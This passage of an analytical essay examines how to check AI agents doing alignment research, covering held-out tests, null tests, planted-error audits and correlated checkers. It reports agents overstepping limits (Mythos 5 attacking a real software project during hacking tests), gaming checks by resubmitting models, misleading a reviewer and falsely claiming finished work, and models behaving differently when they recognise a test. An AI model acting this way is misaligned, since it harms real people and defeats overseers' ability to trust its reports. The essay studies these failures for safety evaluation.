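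| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method, write a short paper describing it, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent had to finish the paper before it saw the result and couldn't change it afterwards, much as physicists commit to an analysis before they look at the data. But an agent could commit to a new method after every result, and the agents received scores for roughly 150 methods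 per failure.

The best of 150 noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical random error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the top method still beat the original model. The gains also carried over to other models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original.

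These held-out benchmarks were new but fairly similar to the old ones. For power seeking, the researchers used unseen games from the same collection. They also required each held-out benchmark to test the same cause of failure as the original. A model may lie because someone pressures it or because someone tells it to, and the researchers treat these as separate problems. A better deception score is therefore evidence that a model lies less under pressure, but little evidence that it has become more honest in general.

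A further test used Petri, in which one model holds a conversation designed to provoke bad behaviour and another model grades the result. Nobody had used these grades to choose the methods. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and length of conversation. But a high benchmark score didn't guarantee a good result in Petri. In an extra run on sycophancy, the agents could only try methods that a model judged surprising. They found one that scored higher on the benchmark than the main run's best, but in the Petri conversations it was barely better than no extra training.

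The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, on all ten failures together. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, using around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5's result is impressive, but the Petri grades were the score it was trying to raise, and Anthropic's own training had to address more than these ten failures.

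### Twenty-eight researchers, one attempt each

For comparison with the agents in the August study, Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours per idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

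But the agents learned from every attempt, while the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. This was a serious handicap because, under the scoring rule, an idea that improves three benchmarks and slightly worsens a fourth scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check for lost abilities. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either, but as a reason to let people design the benchmarks and refine the methods while agents search.

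In a better-controlled experiment, the researchers tested whether human ideas help the agents. They ran the search 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, on the same failures and models, and the results were about equally good. In April, by contrast, giving each agent its own direction had helped a great deal. Chen and colleagues tried something similar on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas. The agents explored more widely at first, but they converged again within about 20 methods and did no better in the end.

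### What the training cost

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", but the check for degradation could miss a large drop. Chen and colleagues tested each model's general knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions, and rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores was entirely below the original model's. The instruction-following test had 200 prompts. At 70% accuracy, each interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so a method could lower accuracy by more than 12 points and still pass.

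Scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop could be noise by itself, but if training had no effect, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. Some of the ten share a starting model, so they aren't fully independent, but the training most likely did some damage. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

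The agents cheated less visibly than in April. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), none of which was among the methods the researchers reported. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or wrote a misleading description to get a banned plan past the reviewer. The 2.4% figure is a minimum because it includes only the cheating the monitor caught. The monitor that confirmed each case was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents.

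Versions of Claude proposed the methods, enforced the rules, held the Petri conversations and graded them. If they share a blind spot, none of these steps would reveal it. The most useful addition would be a replication by another laboratory, with an auditor from a different company. This is possible because the code and benchmarks are public.

### Judging research proposals

Before running any experiment, researchers have to decide which ones are worth running. No benchmark supplies the right answer, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used the opinions of experienced researchers instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety projects in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then judged them:

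1. Four researchers separately scored the three proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence.
2. They split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher then revised the scores.

Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers in one pair preferred the same proposals as those in the other. Overall agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% afterwards, while chance would give 50%. But when a researcher was strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% to 68%.

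For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it improved by as much when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings.

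Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies that it agreed on only about four of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' agreement with the researchers on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

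In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other before answering, but the models couldn't. One of the authors agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion from either side.

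Selecting the clearest cases made the reference answers more consistent, but it also removed many of the comparisons where good judgement would matter most. A model could also score well by sharing the researchers' mistakes, for example if they all overrated a fashionable technique. The study used expert marking, as the First Proof contests did, but mathematicians can find the line where a proof fails, while researchers can't tell from ten minutes with a proposal whether the project would work.

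It lacked a held-out experiment as a check, which here would mean carrying out some of the proposals to see whether the preferred ones led to better research. That would settle some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of all the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal. Another 21% arose because researchers weighed a project's importance, novelty and chance of success differently, and they could still disagree about that after seeing the results.

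## Which practices carry over to overseeing research agents

Anthropic's two experiments borrowed several checks from older sciences, such as held-out tests and methods written down before the results came in. The argument that such practices can help people oversee research agents has three premises:

1. The practice reduced errors in the field where it developed.
2. It did so because certain conditions held there.
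3. The same conditions hold for research done by agents.

The first premise is fairly safe. Blind tests weeded out protein-folding methods that researchers had been excited about, and ATLAS found through null tests that one of its mass windows was biased. Supporting the second mostly means spelling out what each practice needed. CASP, for example, needed laboratories that were solving protein structures anyway. The third premise is doubtful, though it is much more plausible for crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, than for fuzzy ones.

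| Practice | Condition it depends on | Crisp tasks | Fuzzy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind prediction | Someone else has the right answer and the model hasn't seen it | Holds, while unpublished results last | Holds in part, because the "right answer" may be an opinion |
| Calibrated confidence | There are many similar claims with known outcomes | Holds | Fails for one-off verdicts |
| Null tests | Researchers can make data with no effect in them and rerun the whole method | Holds | Rarely holds |
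| Planted signals | Planted effects resemble real ones | Mostly holds | Doubtful |
| Held-out experiments | Someone can safely run an experiment that settles the claim | Usually holds | Holds only for safer substitutes |
| Mechanistic follow-up | The explanation makes new predictions that people can test | Often holds | Holds in part |

### Sealed results as exam questions

A blind test of a research agent needs answers that exist but haven't reached the model. The First Proof organisers used their own unpublished lemmas. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute suggest using research finished after the model's training data end. An examiner could give an agent the question and data the original researchers started with, then compare its conclusion with theirs. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a project,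 to see whether it continues the work as well as people did.

An exam like this should include experiments that failed. If 80% of the published experiments in a field report that a technique worked, an agent that always predicts success will score 80% without understanding anything. Unpublished failures from researchers' own files would help, and they are less likely to have leaked into training data. The questions need replacing as new models come out with later training cutoffs. An agent with internet access may also find the published result.

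On fuzzy tasks, the answer key may be wrong. A finished project shows what the researchers measured, but not always whether they drew the right conclusion from it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed light travelled through. Leading physicists marking an exam in 1880 would have penalised a student who doubted it.

### Predictions registered before an experiment

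When nobody knows the answer yet, an agent can record what it expects from an experiment, and how confident it is, before someone else runs it. The experiment then serves as a held-out test of the agent's prediction. A long record of such predictions shows whether the agent is calibrated. If a well-calibrated agent makes 100 separate predictions with 80% confidence, between about 72 and 88 of them should come true. If only 60 did, the agent would be seriously overconfident.

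Safety verdicts are much harder to check this way. Bowkis and colleagues expect a programme of automated alignment research to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. A company might make a few such estimates a year, and a single wrong verdict of "safe" could be a disaster. To be 95% sure that these verdicts are wrong less than 1% of the time, the company would need about 300 in a row to turn out right, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%.

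One way around this might be to train agents to predict results that people can check, such as a model's score on an honesty test, and hope that the skill carries over to predicting whether a model will scheme. Bowkis and colleagues object that the agents would only learn to predict test results. If the tests are poor measures of honesty, predicting their results well won't help. AlphaFold's confidence scores had a similar limit, since they were well calibrated on ordinary proteins but misleading on proteins that switch between folds.

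Registration also loses much of its value if an agent can keep registering new attempts, as the agents in Anthropic's August experiment could. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that selection among attempts is hard to spot in the final report, so an examiner needs the complete log of the agent's attempts as well as its registered prediction.

### Data with nothing to find

Null tests carry over well to data analysis by agents, and researchers have already run some. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents artificial financial data and asked, in effect, whether any of the supplied variables helped forecast returns. On data where none did, the agents reported success in 16 to 44% of samples, depending on the agent. A standard regression test, corrected for the number of variables it tried, did so in 8%.

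If half of all datasets contained a real predictor and the agents found every one, between 14% and 31% of their positive reports would still be false, compared with 7% for an equally sensitive regression test. When told to use a particular significance level, the agents raised fewer false alarms but missed more real predictors. At equal false-alarm rates, no agent had a clear advantage in detecting a weak predictor. These figures come from one simple kind of problem, so they aren't general error rates for research agents.

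*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) included a null test, in which agents analyzed data that contained no real effect. They answered research questions on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Asked whether having children makes people less likely to have affairs, one agent ran a statistical test that gave a p-value of 0.78, which is no evidence of a link, but it answered 80. It explained that it had balanced the direction of the difference against its significance. The mistake was in the step from the calculation to the conclusion, so rerunning the code wouldn't have revealed it.

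Scientists can also apply a null test to a claim after an agent has made it. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three of Kosmos's claims about how cells respond to radiation, checking, for example, whether randomly chosen sets of genes would have done as well as the ones Kosmos picked. It judged one claim well supported, one plausible and one false. These checks have limitations. Random sets are an imperfect comparison because genes that work together also vary together, and the checks also used the same data as Kosmos.

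Alignment researchers could build null tests too. They could give an agent transcripts of conversations with two identical copies of a model, label one copy "before safety training" and the other "after", and ask how much the training helped. Any improvement the agent reported would be a false alarm. But it is hard to see how to build a null test for a fuzzy question, such as what a set of experiments implies about a model that doesn't exist yet.

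### Papers with planted errors

Planted signals can test the checkers as well as the agents. Several companies sell AI systems that review scientific papers, and two economics societies have arranged to add one, Refine.ink, to their journals' submission process. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, most of them ordinary language models. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper. Refine.ink caught 57 for about $50 a paper, and the worst system caught 30.

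Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something instead of changing it. From one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, which readers need to judge whether the researchers had picked out their best results. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which matter to anyone who has to read the reviews. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers in the run where it caught 71 errors, and 704 in a run where it caught 66. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have been about real flaws in the original papers.

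In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the twelve systems both the altered and the clean copies.

| Type of error | Best system, astrophysics | Best system, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inconsistent numbers | 91% | 91% |
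| Faulty mathematics | 76% | 91% |
| Contradictions and other general errors | 82% | 84% |
| Misreported citations | 47% | 60% |

No single system was best at everything. In astrophysics, the 47% detection rate for citations came from Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which is required to open the cited papers. No other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code, a coding agent, could have fetched the cited papers but never did. Replacing a one-sentence request for a review with detailed instructions raised Claude Code's detection rate by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning.

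For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections to the clean copies were clearly false. Objections to mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Other language models made most of these judgements, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

Both studies support planting errors to compare checkers on crisp tasks. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, weak experiments and doubtful interpretations because these generally have no clear right answer. Even on crisp tasks, nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones agents make. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining the results of earlier studies but couldn't read one study's numbers because they were in an image. It made up numbers from partial information, then reported precise effects with confidence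 intervals. A reviewer who saw only the finished paper might find nothing wrong.

Checkers with access to an agent's records can still miss such problems. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used AI auditors to compare agents' claims with the records of their work. In one report, Kosmos had inflated a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. In another, a coding agent had removed a warning that it had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it, which is a form of leakage. All three auditors missed this omission. The errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were also omissions.

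### Checkers that miss the same errors

Adding checkers helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. Suppose each of ten checkers misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given error is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose they all miss the same 10% of errors, and each independently misses 22% of the rest. Each checker still misses about 30% overall, so testing them one at a time would not distinguish this case from the first.

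| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.05% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.00% |

With the blind spot, checkers after the third add almost nothing. Litvak's results look more like the right-hand column. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, we would expect, from their individual scores, about 0.015 of the 100 errors to escape all of them, but seven did. Independence was unlikely because some of the systems were versions of the same model and some errors are harder to spot. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

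Two checkers can share a blind spot even when the correlation between them is low. In the example above, it is only 0.26. Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 among six reviewers on the astrophysics papers, so those figures alone can't rule out a blind spot that covers a tenth of all errors. Researchers have to count the errors that every checker missed, which they can do only if they planted those errors or found them some other way.

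The best remedy is to combine checkers that work in different ways. Skepthical's and Claude Code's detections of errors in citations and numbers were almost uncorrelated (0.04), probably because one read the cited papers and the other wrote scripts to check the arithmetic. A proof checker or a laboratory measurement has even less in common with a language model.

The same problem arises when people combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming, but that all rest on one assumption about how such models work. Suppose a reader initially gives the model a 50% chance of scheming. A safe model would pass the test in every paper, and a scheming one would pass each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes lower the chance of scheming to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which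 case a scheming model would pass all ten tests, the chance of scheming is still about 9%. Every paper could be accurate and the combined estimate of the risk could still be far too low. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same issue about safety techniques, which companies often combine in the hope that they won't all fail together.

### Asking why an agent misbehaved

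Mechanistic follow-up carries over surprisingly well, because researchers can rerun an agent with one thing changed, which they can't do with a galaxy cluster. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Its written reasoning described the project's maintainer as part of the simulation.

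Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used a simulation to test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nobody real would be hurt. They restarted the model just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary of its earlier work, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four additions, the model usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

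The obvious explanation failed, and Järviniemi and colleagues instead think the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it finish its task. For example, it took a settings file for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer who used the tool would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments they recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training put too much reward on completing tasks, but they can't test that without knowing how Anthropic trained the model. They also relied on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

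### Agents that recognise a test

Scientists developed every practice in the table for systems that can't detect when they are being tested. AlphaFold processes a CASP target like any other sequence, but an agent may notice that a task looks artificial and behave differently.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often they would attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, and identified it 45% of the time when the researchers asked about the exercise's purpose. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better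 alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 18%. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 2%.

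Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it said that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed that real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation when they aren't. That seems right, and it makes bad behaviour in a simulation more informative than good behaviour.

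An agent's ability to recognise a test matters when researchers use its behaviour on a few tasks to predict its behaviour on others, as with exam questions, null tests and honesty benchmarks. It doesn't matter for a proof that Lean accepts, because Lean checks the proof itself. LIGO handled a similar problem by occasionally planting fake signals, so that analysts couldn't be sure whether a signal was real. Examiners could likewise mix a few sealed questions into an agent's ordinary work, which would at least make them harder to recognise than a separate exam.

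### The case that errors will go undetected

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is scheming. They give several reasons to expect its errors to be harder to find than those in human research:

- Training on human approval rewards convincing mistakes wherever people's judgement is poor.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it, which a human researcher is unlikely to do.
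- Agents that share training data and internal numbers tend to make the same errors.
- Agents produce so much work that reviewers may have to rush.
- Some arguments about very advanced systems may be too difficult for people to follow.

In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like these. But in alignment research, the first sign of an overconfident assessment could be a dangerous model already in use.

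Some of these reasons have stronger evidence than others. Litvak's results support the point about shared errors, and OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts at once shows how quickly agents can produce more than reviewers can check. For errors more generally, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents make serious errors, but they are weak evidence that errors go undetected, because the developers caught these ones.

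Human research isn't a high standard either. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 peer-reviewed machine-learning papers. More than half were in mathematics or formulas. Some may be false alarms, and many are probably minor. To test whether agents' errors are harder to catch than people's, researchers could give the same reviewers papers by both, with the authorship hidden, and then check the papers' claims by experiment.

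One reply to Bowkis and colleagues, plausible for careful readers, is that people who know some alignment research is unreliable will trust all of it less. Progress would then be slower than the volume of research suggests, but nobody would be badly misled. This depends on readers knowing how much to discount the work, and a company in a hurry to release a model has a reason to discount it too little.

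The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), written before the institute's paper. He argues that much alignment research is empirical and resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, where experiments and formal proofs don't help much and people can only judge an argument by thinking it through. He also admits that people often judge research partly by who did it. They may have good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, but it may be harder to know this about an AI.

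Carlsmith also expects help from outside alignment research, because companies that want to automate other kinds of research will face many of the same problems in evaluating it and have a commercial reason to solve them. He worries that the solutions could come too late, when AI systems are already improving too quickly for alignment research to keep up.

Bowkis and colleagues agree with Carlsmith that science corrects itself well where hypotheses are easy to test. They differ mainly over how much a decision about a new model can rest on empirical results. Carlsmith seems right about individual experiments such as Anthropic's, which another laboratory could repeat. But someone must still judge what results from small models and known failures imply about a larger model that may fail in new ways, and ordinary science has a weaker record on such questions.

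For the harder part, Carlsmith proposes having agents do a great deal of empirical work on evaluation itself, such as testing ways for people to supervise AI systems and detect scheming. Trials with planted errors and sealed results suit this work well, because agents could run thousands of them and people could check a random sample of the scoring.
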